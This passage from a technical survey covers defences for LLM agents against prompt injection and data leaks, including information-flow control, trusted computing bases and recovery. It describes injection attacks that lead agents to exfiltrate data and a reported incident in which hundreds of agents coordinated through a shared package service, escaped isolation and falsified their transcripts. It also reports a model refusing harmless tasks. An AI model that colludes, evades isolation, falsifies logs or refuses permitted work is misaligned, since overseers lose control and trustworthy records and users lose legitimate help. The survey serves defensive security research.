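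The researchers demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs as without the attack. The notification agent received the summary as part of its instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to that address. Its planner had copied the details into the new program as fixed text, so a confidentiality policy on the email tool might not have recognised them as private.

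Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the gap is general for teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. If such a team has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, the team lacks control-flow integrity, even when every member has it. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to call one tool and pass the result to another, which is a large part of what people use agents for. The agent with the untrusted tool has either a child or a parent. It can put the tool's result into an instruction to its child, or return the result to its parent, which can send it back in a second instruction. Either way, some agent ends up planning from untrusted text.

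The repair, Multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The orchestrator's instruction becomes a fixed sentence, such as "Pay the bill in the attached variables", and the report is passed separately in the variables. The payment agent's planner reads only the sentence and writes a program that fetches the variables when it runs. The interpreter enforces this separation by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their labels when passed to the next agent, so the payment tool's policy can still check whether the account number came from an invoice.

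| Design | What a planning model reads | What stops the payment to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Ana's request and the tool descriptions | The payment tool's policy, when the program calls the tool |
| FIDES | Ana's request, trusted results and the names of hidden variables | The payment tool's policy, when the planner calls the tool |
| SPA | Ana's request, the tool descriptions and descriptions of stored results | The verifier, before any tool runs |
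| Multi-CaMeL | The instruction from the agent above, with no tool output in it | The payment tool's policy, using the label that came with the account number |

Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover agents that message one another as equals or work from a shared queue. The current software also inherits CaMeL's failure to track branches that a program doesn't take, so some untrusted data could still reach an instruction.

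### Scores on AgentDojo

Most of the published measurements come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill. Its injection tasks are an attacker's goals, and testers plant instructions for them in the emails, files and web pages that the agent will read. Testers pair each user task with every injection task in the same environment. The version that Girrens and Wang used has 949 attacked runs, with 560 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking.

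Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Task completion, which most papers call utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes.

| Defence and test | Models | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% |
| Flow control in SPA, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% and 0.0% | 53% and 29% |
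| Flow control in SPA, AgentDojo with linked requests | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.3% and 0.2% | 63% and 35% |
| CaMeL in each agent, MultiAgentDojo | Five models, averaged | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer on AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo | Five models, averaged | 12.9% and 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer on AssetOpsBench |

The rows use different models and baselines, so they don't form a ranking. "Without" means an ordinary agent in every row except SPA's, where it means the same one-shot planner with flow control switched off. Even then, the planner resists most attacks.

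The FIDES results are from 2025 and used a model from 2024. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks, measured against an ordinary planner under the same policies. With the four environments weighted equally, an unprotected planner completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary planner with policies 42%, and FIDES with policies 50%. FIDES therefore made up about a fifth of the drop caused by the policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary planner with policies grew to 16 points.

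The result of zero successful attacks also depended on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying FIDES wouldn't know which fields attackers would choose, so it would probably have to distrust more of them and block more work. The tested policies also didn't check the arguments of tool calls, so a payment that the planner had chosen in a trusted context could still have gone to the thief's account.

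SPA's results suggest that planning before reading stops most of AgentDojo's attacks. With flow control off, only four attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. Turning it on stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks, as the table shows. On the version with linked requests, at least two of the remaining "successes" were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected the plan and nothing had happened. Girrens and Wang caution that this attack is a weak test of stored injections. When they let later planners read stored values directly, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

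They also tried hiding the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, since a malicious tool's description could influence the plan. The planner then had to invent the tools it needed, and a second stage matched them to real ones. About three quarters of attempts failed at the matching stage, and completion on AgentDojo fell to 14.1% even without flow control.

The most recent results come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who created MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under an orchestrator. (One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL and is now at the AI Sequrity Company.) With no defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. AgentDojo therefore measures a defence's drawbacks better than its protection for the newest models. Its attacks don't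 adapt to their target, and they cite a large public competition in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model.

Giving each agent its own CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and the remaining ones were all cases of boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. Zero successful attacks in 949 runs per model is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for attacks of this kind. The researchers set no policies on the tools, so their results measure only control-flow integrity, not whether the system would catch a wrong account number in a planned payment.

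They measured the loss in task completion on MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator shares among four specialists. Removing 29 impossible tasks left 112. CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete program before seeing any data, although the trend on MultiAgentDojo was less regular.

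Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret. The paper reports that the model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the environment as a security test. But the model completed 69.1% of those 97 tasks with no defence, so either the refusals come from other configurations or some refused tasks still counted as completed.

These designs also need more model calls. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the calls and processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's published response times. They say that storing common plans and using ordinary parsers for structured data could cut delays and token use by up to half. That figure comes from unpublished tests at their company, SentinelAI.

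### Tasks that become harder or impossible

An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read the data. If Ana asks her agent to do everything on her to-do list, the list determines which tools the agent needs. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final response would solve it for all possible data. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, including 7 of the 16 in banking and 9 of the 21 in Slack. FIDES is designed to block most of the banking tasks that tell the agent to follow instructions in a file.

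The designs differ when untrusted data determines only whether an action happens. Suppose Ana says, "Pay this supplier $480 if the invoice is due today." The payee and the amount are trusted, but the date comes from the untrusted invoice. CaMeL's control-flow rule permits the payment because the program already contains both branches. FIDES permits it if the policy allows one untrusted bit. SPA rejects it because everything inside the branch inherits the date's label. This prevents the supplier from influencing the payment by writing today's date, but Ana knew the supplier could do that when she made the request.

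SPA also blocks a call if any argument is untrusted. With flow control on, the verifier rejected about 53% of the AgentDojo runs. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while letting the body come from a web search. Girrens and Wang suggest adding rules like this to SPA, along with limited endorsements.

A plan that can't change may also continue after something has gone wrong. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program had no step to check for substitutions, so it carried on. In Ana's system, a reader agent that couldn't find June's invoice might return May's, and the program would pay May's bill a second time.

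Hiding data can also cause the planner to make mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. With FIDES, the planner could see the transaction amounts, but the descriptions were in hidden variables. It treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The planner broke no flow rule, and AgentDojo scored this as a success even though the planner had guessed.

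A permitted flow can also carry wrong values. The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, so its answers may be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes a summary to be empty. None of these designs would catch a wrong amount on Ana's bill unless her contract required a separate check of it.

Asking the user is a common way to let blocked work continue. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk for companies that use CaMeL. Read-only actions on open data need only a basic check of where the data came from. Changes within the user's own environment need confirmation if an argument is untrusted. Irreversible or external actions, such as payments, need the full policy check and approval with multi-factor authentication. Tallam and Miller support the proposal with results from other access-control systems but don't test it on agents.

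The lowest level needs care because a read-only action can still send data out, as the `ping` attack on Claude Code did. Requiring Ana to approve payments would help only if the request showed her the account number beside the one in her register. If she were asked only whether to pay $480, the request would look normal, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming actions. Microsoft's policy for posting to Teams is better because it shows the user who would gain access.

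Tallam and Miller also propose scanning the user's first request for injected text and the agent's final answer for instructions aimed at a person. CaMeL treats the request as trusted and doesn't inspect the answer. Both scans depend on recognising suspicious wording, so they can reduce the risk but can't offer the kind of guarantee CaMeL's interpreter provides.

### Permitted routes and shared memory

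ControlValve limits which agents may call which others. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a language model first uses trusted information to write a graph of permitted calls and a plain-English rule for each arrow in the graph. During the task, ordinary code checks every call against the graph. A second model then judges whether the call's content and context obey the rule for that arrow.

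For Ana, the graph could let the orchestrator call the reader agent and then the payment agent, with no arrow from either of them to email. The code would block any attempt to email her statement. The payment to the thief would use a permitted arrow, so stopping it would depend on the judging model detecting the wrong account. The graph may also allow too much, because a model wrote it, and any such mistake would last for the whole task.

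*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every participant and every piece of data one number, and a lower number means both more trusted and more sensitive. An agent may read and act on data at its own level. It may also read less trusted data, but can't act on it until a trusted component, the verifier, approves. It can't read data more sensitive than its own level. Ana's payment agent could therefore read the invoice, including the injected sentence, but the runtime would block the payment until the verifier judged the content safe, relevant to the task and consistent with the logs.

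A single number is simpler than two labels but can't express some of Ana's rules. Her register entry for the supplier must be reliable enough to use for payments, but the supplier is allowed to see it because it contains the supplier's own account number. A low number would hide the entry from the supplier, and a high one would make it unusable for payments. The verifier can make an exception, but the protection then depends on that exception rather than on the number.

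SAFEFLOW also lets agents earn trust through good behaviour. It estimates each agent's reliability from its recent record, and the verifier may promote an agent whose score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If every operation counted equally and the score began from a neutral estimate, 49 clean operations in a row would raise it to 50/51, just above 0.98. SAFEFLOW gives sensitive operations more weight, but a good record is still weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it has just read a hostile invoice, and an agent hijacked by that invoice would keep all the trust it had earned earlier.

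SAFEFLOW adds locks on shared data for agents that work at the same time. If each payment agent had to hold the lock while it checked and paid an invoice, two agents couldn't both find the invoice unpaid and both pay it. Li and colleagues report that SAFEFLOW had better security and task completion than existing frameworks on their own benchmark. The benchmark has 332 scenarios with deceptive screens or text and 25 in which two to five agents compete for shared resources.

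Shared memory also needs rules about who can read it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) labels each memory with its audience, meaning everyone present when the agent recorded it. The agent can use the memory in a later conversation only if everyone now present belongs to that audience. If Ana discusses her budget with Ben and Chloe, the agent may recall it in a conversation with Ben alone, but not once a supplier joins. A summary of several memories gets the intersection of their audiences, or the agent stores separate summaries. If the agent can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public memories.

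Ana can widen one item's audience with an explicit grant, which the system checks separately from the original audience. Suppose an item's audience is Ana and Ben, and Ana later grants it to herself and Chloe. The agent may recall the item with Ben or with Chloe, but not with both, because neither list includes everyone present. Summaries don't inherit the grant, so it can't persist in a new item after Ana withdraws it.

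Liu, an independent researcher, tested the rule on 10,000 generated conversation histories. No forbidden memory entered any of the 200,000 assembled contexts, while a search by relevance alone exposed forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts. The absence of leaks follows from the design, so the improvement in recall is the more useful result. The share of relevant, permitted memories found among the top five results was 0.30 higher than with the unrestricted search, because forbidden memories no longer took up places. This is a rare case in which a flow rule improved the agent's work. The rule covers only who may read a memory, so a false memory can still reach everyone allowed to read it.

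### Enforcement in the runtime or in the database

The designs above put their checks in the software that runs the agent. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that databases should enforce flow rules themselves, as they already enforce access rules. An administrator would write each rule once, and it would apply to every agent and program that uses the database.

The FlowGuard prototype bases its rules on provenance, meaning which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Recording provenance for every query can be slow, so FlowGuard rewrites the query to compute only what the rule needs. Suppose a rule requires each figure in a public report to combine data from at least three people. FlowGuard adds a count of distinct people to the query and drops any row where the count is below three. Other rules can stop the whole query.

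FlowGuard can also control changes of state. One of its rules lets a user's status change only from "created" to "verified", and Summers and colleagues list paying invoices among the other uses. Ana's company could allow a payment to move from "requested" to "approved" only if the payment's account matches the supplier register. That rule would hold even if a hijacked agent wrote the update and the agent's framework had no flow control.

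In early tests on part of a standard database benchmark, FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries. Two methods that first recorded provenance had at least ten times FlowGuard's overhead. The tests used one simple rule, and the paper doesn't measure how well FlowGuard protects a working agent.

FlowGuard's rule against prompt injection is cruder than quarantine. Each row has a mark that shows whether it has been sanitised, and the database drops any result that depends on an unsanitised row. Ana's agent couldn't read the invoice until a person or a program had marked it as safe. If that program only searches for suspicious phrases, an attacker can reword the sentence to get the invoice marked as safe. In FIDES, by contrast, the agent can use the invoice while it remains untrusted.

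A database also can't track data after it leaves. Once a query result enters a model's context, FlowGuard can't determine whether the model's next request depends on it. Summers and colleagues leave agents that take several steps and use outside tools to later research. A runtime can track data through those steps, but its checks don't apply to a program that connects to the database directly.

The privacy defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* takes ownership labels from the origin of stored records and checks every write and share in a component outside the agent's conversation. The tests included attackers who disguised requests for private data as ordinary collaboration. Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. In a live test with Gmail and Notion,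 leakage under one attack was zero, compared with 34.7% for a prompt-based defence. The system isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so it would need something like FIDES or CaMeL in front of it.

In Ana's case, checks in both the runtime and the database would close gaps that either check alone would leave. The runtime would keep the invoice's label on the account number until the payment tool received it, and the database would block approval of a payment whose account didn't match the register. If the payments table also recorded where each account number came from, the runtime would have to fill in that column, because a model that could write to it might record the thief's account as coming from the register.

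## The trusted computing base

If the runtime records where each account number came from, the safety of Ana's money depends on the runtime. A bug could make it record the thief's account as coming from the register, and the database would approve the payment. The designs described so far move decisions from the model to other components. Those components belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), on which the contract's security claims depend.

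### Three demands on a reference monitor

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) traces the reference monitor to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. Security engineers traditionally require that the system always invoke the monitor, that attackers be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify.

The first requirement is complete mediation, which means that the monitor must check every action that matters. If the payment agent can also read a file that contains the bank's web password, it can pay without calling the payment tool or going through the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to span several checkpoints, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they cover all of these actions.

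Tampering includes changing the data the monitor relies on. In an attack called SpAIware, a hostile web page or document caused ChatGPT's Mac application to store the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, which is supposed to hold the user's preferences. The application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB. Any part of the TCB that an agent can reach must withstand hostile input, just as an operating system must cope with any request from a hostile program.

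The third requirement is the hardest to meet in practice. A program that checks a payee against a register and keeps a running total can be short, but it runs on an operating system that nobody can fully verify.

Bhattarai and Vu state the resulting guarantee as a theorem. If the gate in front of the tools is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, no output from the model can cause an action that the gate denies. An engineer still has to show that the real gate meets those conditions, as with the similar theorem by David and colleagues.

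### Whether the model belongs inside

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the trusted computing base of agentic systems as probabilistic because it rests on language models. The paper identifies three problems with this. A monitor that refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time still allows 1% of them. Nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy. And attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and searching should reduce the number needed.

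*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the model must stay outside the TCB. Its disagreement with the earlier paper is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier paper describes how many agents work now, while the later one recommends how to build them. Several researchers worked on both papers, and Christodorescu and colleagues already favoured deterministic checks outside the model and doubted that anyone could build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

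Part of the difference comes from how the TCB is defined. Christodorescu and colleagues define it as something an attacker cannot influence, which would exclude any model that reads a stranger's invoice. If the TCB instead means the components a claim relies on, whether it includes the model depends on the claim.

Suppose Ana's only protection is an instruction in the payment agent's prompt that forbids payments to unregistered accounts. The agent's model is then in the TCB, because her money is safe only if the model follows that instruction. Once a monitor checks the payee against the register, the model is no longer in the TCB for that claim. But if Ana also wants a guarantee that the payment matches the amount on the invoice, the TCB must include the reader agent's model, because it extracts the amount. The entry "No language model" in her contract is correct for the payee and the $500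 limit, but it would be wrong for the invoice guarantee.

An attacker might guess a signing key by luck, but cryptographers can show that the chance is negligible under stated assumptions, whatever the attacker sends. The objection to models is that they are probabilistic and no comparable bound exists when an attacker chooses their input. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can't provide a guarantee if trusted and untrusted text arrive in one stream, because some attacker's text will always have a nonzero chance of succeeding. They only sketch a proof, and that chance could be one in three or one in a trillion, so their argument doesn't establish how dangerous a particular model is.

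### A model as judge

Some rules require judgements that ordinary code can't make, such as whether an outage justifies changing a firewall. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) of OpenKedge let outside validators, which may include language models, make these judgements. When an agent proposes a change to a company's cloud systems, a component called the airlock collects the approvals the policy requires and then signs a certificate. A broker, the only component that can make the change, checks the certificate before acting.

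He and Yu put the airlock and the broker in the TCB and leave the validators out. That is correct for their claim that no change happens without the required approvals, because the airlock can check the validators' signatures. But a signature doesn't show that the validator judged well, so if the company wants to claim that every change was justified, the validators belong in the TCB too.

The same applies to the component that scores a proposal's risk, which He and Yu also leave outside the trusted computing base. The score determines how much scrutiny the proposal gets, so an error could send a dangerous change through the lightest checks. They call such parts "security-relevant", but the company's claim still depends on them.

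A safer arrangement, like the rule for releasing data in *Agent libOS*, lets the judge refuse but never approve. Code first applies the fixed rules to Ana's payment, and the judge model can then block it if the invoice looks forged. If an attacker fools that model, Ana loses the extra protection but still has her register check and her limit. A second model does not provide independent protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised inputs against a model and its guard separately and then bypassed both together.

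### What five systems trust

Two more systems put their checks below the software that runs the agent. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses processors that protect a program from the machine's owner. The table compares what five systems trust: these two, Muruaga's monitor for forbidden combinations, He and Yu's airlock, and Bhattarai and Vu's gate.

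| Component | Muruaga | He and Yu | Bhattarai and Vu | Cui and colleagues | Bodea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Signed configuration | Policy engine and versioned store | Policy engine | List confirmed by a person | Rules from users and agent providers |
| Identity provider | Trusted | Assumes authenticated components | Not listed | Not listed | Hardware vendors' certificates |
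| Monitor | Decision service and gateway | Airlock and broker | Parser, flow checker and tool adapters | Kernel checks and control program | Orchestrator in the trusted runtime |
| Keys | Trusted | Trusted | Not listed | Not listed | Rooted in the hardware |
| Audit store | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Separate from enforcement | Runtime protects the log, disks untrusted |
| Operating system | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Trusted | Cloud host's system untrusted |
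| Human approver | Approval service trusted | Approval console outside the TCB | Not listed | Final choice trusted | Not listed, though some actions need consent |

A system may still need a component marked "Not listed". Three of the five lists omit the operating system, but anyone who controls the machine a monitor runs on can probably change the monitor's decisions. Bodea and colleagues' design excludes the cloud company's operating system but still trusts another, because the trusted runtime in their prototype is based on Linux.

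The systems differ most in how far they trust people. Cui and colleagues trust the person's final choice, but warn that confirmation shows who authorised the rules, not whether the rules are good. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that people can undermine a monitor when users misread permission requests, administrators write policies that allow too much, or developers introduce bugs. If Ana can approve an exception, her understanding of the request is part of the TCB for that payment.

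### Trusted parts that are easy to miss

Some trusted parts look like ordinary settings or data. If a system enforces information-flow rules, its TCB includes whatever assigns the labels those rules use. An administrator who installs a new tool and leaves its output marked as trusted can therefore undo the protection without changing the monitor.

Directories such as Ana's supplier register matter for the same reason. Bodea and colleagues' runtime also depends on a directory, a trusted registry from which it fetches agents, models and policies.

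Tool descriptions are also trusted, because planners such as CaMeL's and SPA's read them before writing a plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents need instructions from tool descriptions and add-ons, but the source of such instructions is hard to assess. A contract could require a person to review each description and the runtime to reject any description that has changed since its review.

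Muruaga's monitor depends on a table that assigns each tool to a type of action. If the table lists `ping` as reading data, a rule against reading secrets and then sending them out won't stop an agent from sending them with `ping`. The clocks are also part of the trusted computing base. He and Yu assume that the clocks on different machines roughly agree, and Ana's midnight deadline depends on the same assumption.

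### Rules in the kernel

An agent that can run commands can cause the same effect in many ways. It might run a script that starts another program, which then opens a network connection. A check on the first tool call would examine only the script. Cui and colleagues, some of whom work for China Greatwall Technology Group, put the check in the Linux kernel, which handles file and network requests from all of these programs.

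The contract gives each listed file or folder one of three rules. `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` blocks access, and `no_egress` lets a program read the file but then cuts that program off from the network. A model may suggest the rules, but a person must confirm each one. The launcher creates the agent's process and doesn't let it run until the rules are in place.

Suppose Ana's bank statement has the `no_egress` rule. When the payment agent opens it, the kernel marks the agent's process and refuses any later attempt to send data, even over a connection that was already open. If the agent copies the statement into a temporary file, the kernel marks that file too, and any program that reads it loses network access. Programs that the agent starts also inherit the mark, so the rule should stop the agent from leaking a secret through `ping`, although Cui and colleagues didn't test that attack.

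The system passed all 570 runs of its security tests, which consisted of 19 tests run 30 times each. These were deterministic conformance tests based on the system's own threat model, and they involved no language model. The results are good evidence that the implemented rules work on the tested routes, but they don't show how the system would handle a real agent's work.

For programs that only opened and read files, the system increased running time by 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a physical one. The physical machine ran the same tests much faster, so the fixed work of each check took a larger share of the time. ActPlane, the most similar competing system, increased running time by 33% to 61% in the virtual machine and by 137% to 179% on the physical one. The delay would probably matter less for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

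The kernel monitors files and connections, but it can't distinguish a payment to the supplier from a payment to the thief. It also has no list of approved destinations. If the payment agent reads the statement to check the balance, it can no longer contact the bank, and the system has no ordinary way to lift the restriction during a task. Ana would need a separate trusted program that reads the statement and reports only whether the account holds enough money. That report would also carry the mark unless someone added a trusted way to release it. The system also doesn't cover unlisted files, implicit flows and some forms of communication between programs.

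### Trusted hardware and attestation

Kernel rules don't help if the attacker controls the machine. When Ana and her supplier let their agents negotiate, each side needs a reason to trust the computer that runs the agents. Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it. A confidential graphics processor gives the model the same protection.

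Attestation lets a user check what is running there. The user sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing this number and a digest of the software that started first. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The user also receives digests of the components loaded later, a report on the graphics processor, and a key for an encrypted connection. If the digests match the expected values, the user can send data over the connection. Omega then measures the agent and its model separately, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole process for every request.

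Bodea and colleagues used a proof tool called Tamarin to verify this protocol against an attacker who controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers the protocol's design but not its code.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though caching can avoid most of the repeated work. Excluding attestation, each step of an agent's task took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter but provide less isolation. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds.

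Omega places many agents in one virtual machine and relies on the processor's privilege levels to separate the agents from the trusted runtime. The prototype doesn't yet use those levels, and the researchers also tested it without the trusted startup sequence. They estimate that adding the separation would increase running time by at most 0.03%, but their tests provide no evidence that the separation works.

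Like a workload identity, a matching digest shows which software is running but not how its model will behave after reading an invoice. Omega addresses the model's behavior with policies outside the agent. Without them, five kinds of attack on an open model succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. With policies written for those attacks, none succeeded, although stopping one kind depended on the user refusing to confirm the action.

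### A channel nobody declared

If two agents can use the same service, giving them no connection to each other isn't enough to enforce a contract that forbids them to communicate. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the shared service was OpenAI's internal service for installing software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through this service, and about 700 took part in the attack.

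The agents needed only the permissions for installing packages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, understands that the service was never designed to keep its users apart. If 1,200 agents can both read and write to a service, it creates a possible route between each of 1,438,800 ordered pairs of agents, so it makes more sense for a contract to list shared services than forbidden pairs. The contract should state who can write to each service and who can read what others have written. In Ana's system, a notes field in the supplier register could carry text from the reader agent to the payment agent, even if every direct message between them passed the monitor.

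OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the use of unauthorised channels and adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete mediation, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. It argues, fairly, that the incident doesn't prove containment futile. But the case does show how a large general-purpose service can become part of the TCB even though nobody designed it for that role.

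The incident also breaks two common assumptions. Muruaga's threat model normally considers one compromised participant at a time and assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. Here, hundreds of agents in separate runs worked together without an outsider directing them. Many had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible.

Logs also need care, because some agents learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, from a set of around 1,300. An audit record is more reliable if the tool or monitor writes it from the action it carried out and stores it where the agent can't reach it.

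These figures have limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where noted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the same investigation, so agreement between the two accounts isn't fully independent confirmation.

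Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A model's behaviour matters even when the model is outside the TCB, because a model that keeps probing will find weaknesses that a better-behaved one would leave alone.

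### Covert channels

Engineers could have listed the package service and blocked its use for messages. A covert channel is harder to list because it carries information through something not intended for communication, such as the timing of an event. Suppose a hijacked payment agent knows Ana's balance and may pay the supplier at any minute of an eight-hour day. The supplier sees when the money arrives, so the agent can send information by choosing one of 480 minutes. Even if the payee, amount and reference are all correct, one payment can carry log₂ 480, or about 8.9 bits, which is enough to place the balance in one of 480 ranges.

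The systems differ in whether they try to stop such leaks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines secure information flow to include side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing even if no program is trying to send it. Bodea and colleagues exclude side channels. Their runtime also batches requests from several agents together, so one agent might be able to tell from a slow reply that another is busy.

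A contract can at least limit the choices an outsider can observe. If Ana's company released all approved payments at noon, the agent could no longer signal by choosing the minute of payment. It could still signal by choosing the day, unless the contract fixed that too. Suppliers would also wait longer for their money.

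## Recovery after a failure or breach

Suppose someone edits the supplier register, and Ana's $480 goes to the thief at 10 a.m. She notices at noon. Her contract requires the monitor to refuse further calls and cancel the grant, and the payment service to request the money back from the bank. Those are three of the five things a recovery clause has to cover. The contract doesn't cover the agents' own state, such as a note in shared memory that the supplier has a new bank account. It also doesn't specify what would show that the system can safely pay invoices again.

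| Task | In Ana's case | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further effects | Refuse payment calls and halt the agents | Transfers already scheduled at the bank |
| Revoke authority | Cancel the grant and all grants that descend from it | Passwords or tokens the agents obtained from other services |
| Restore internal state | Return memory and task records to a point before the breach | The missing $480 |
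| Compensate for effects | Recall the payment | Money the bank can't recover |
| Show that the property holds again | Check the grants, memory, register and bank statement | Losses nobody can reverse |

Recovery tasks can interfere with one another. *Lingering Authority* (2026), which studies temporary permissions for coding agents, points out that revocation stops only new decisions unless the software rechecks authority immediately before each effect. Without that check, a payment that the monitor approved at 11:59 and queued would still go out after Ana cancelled the agent's authority. Revocation can also block compensation. If only the payment agent could request a recall, cancelling its authority would leave nobody able to ask for the money back. Ana's contract avoids this by having the payment service request recalls.

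### A payment sent twice

Recovery can cause a loss. Suppose the payment agent pays the right supplier and then asks the supplier's website for a receipt. The website sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent before it has recorded the payment. The agent's software restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from just before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays the invoice again. Because it uses a new reference number, the bank treats the request as new, and the supplier receives a total of $960.

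*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The paper attributes the second payments to language models rewriting their requests after a restore. But in these trials the agent generated its random reference after the checkpoint, so an ordinary program that did the same would also have paid twice.

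Ana's limit of one payment helps only if the count of payments survives the crash. If the count is part of the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint resets it to zero. If the monitor counts uses of each token, the restored agent might obtain a new token for the same approval, and the count would start again. Even a count that survives isn't enough, because the crash might have happened before the bank received the request. Refusing to retry would then leave the supplier unpaid.

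The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for each intended payment. When the bank receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The model shouldn't generate the key, for the reason just described. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a regenerated request may differ from the original, so computing the key from the request's wording is risky too. The key should come from a durable ledger, a record kept outside the agent that survives crashes and stays unchanged when the agent is restored.

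Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe such a ledger, called CapLease. It handles each payment in three steps:

- **Issue.** When Ana confirms the payment, the ledger creates a record that ties her confirmation to a standard form of the request. If an agent asks again in different words, it receives the same record.
- **Prepare.** Before anyone contacts the bank, the ledger marks the payment as prepared and computes its key. Only one request can make this change, so two agents working at once can't both start the payment.
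- **Commit.** The bank returns a receipt that contains the key, and the ledger marks the payment as committed.

The key is

key = hash(record number, slot number, tool name)

The slot number distinguishes multiple payments that Ana has approved under the same record. None of the three inputs comes from the agent's wording, so the restored agent gets the same key as before.

| When the agent crashes | What the ledger shows | What happens on a retry |
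|---|---|---|
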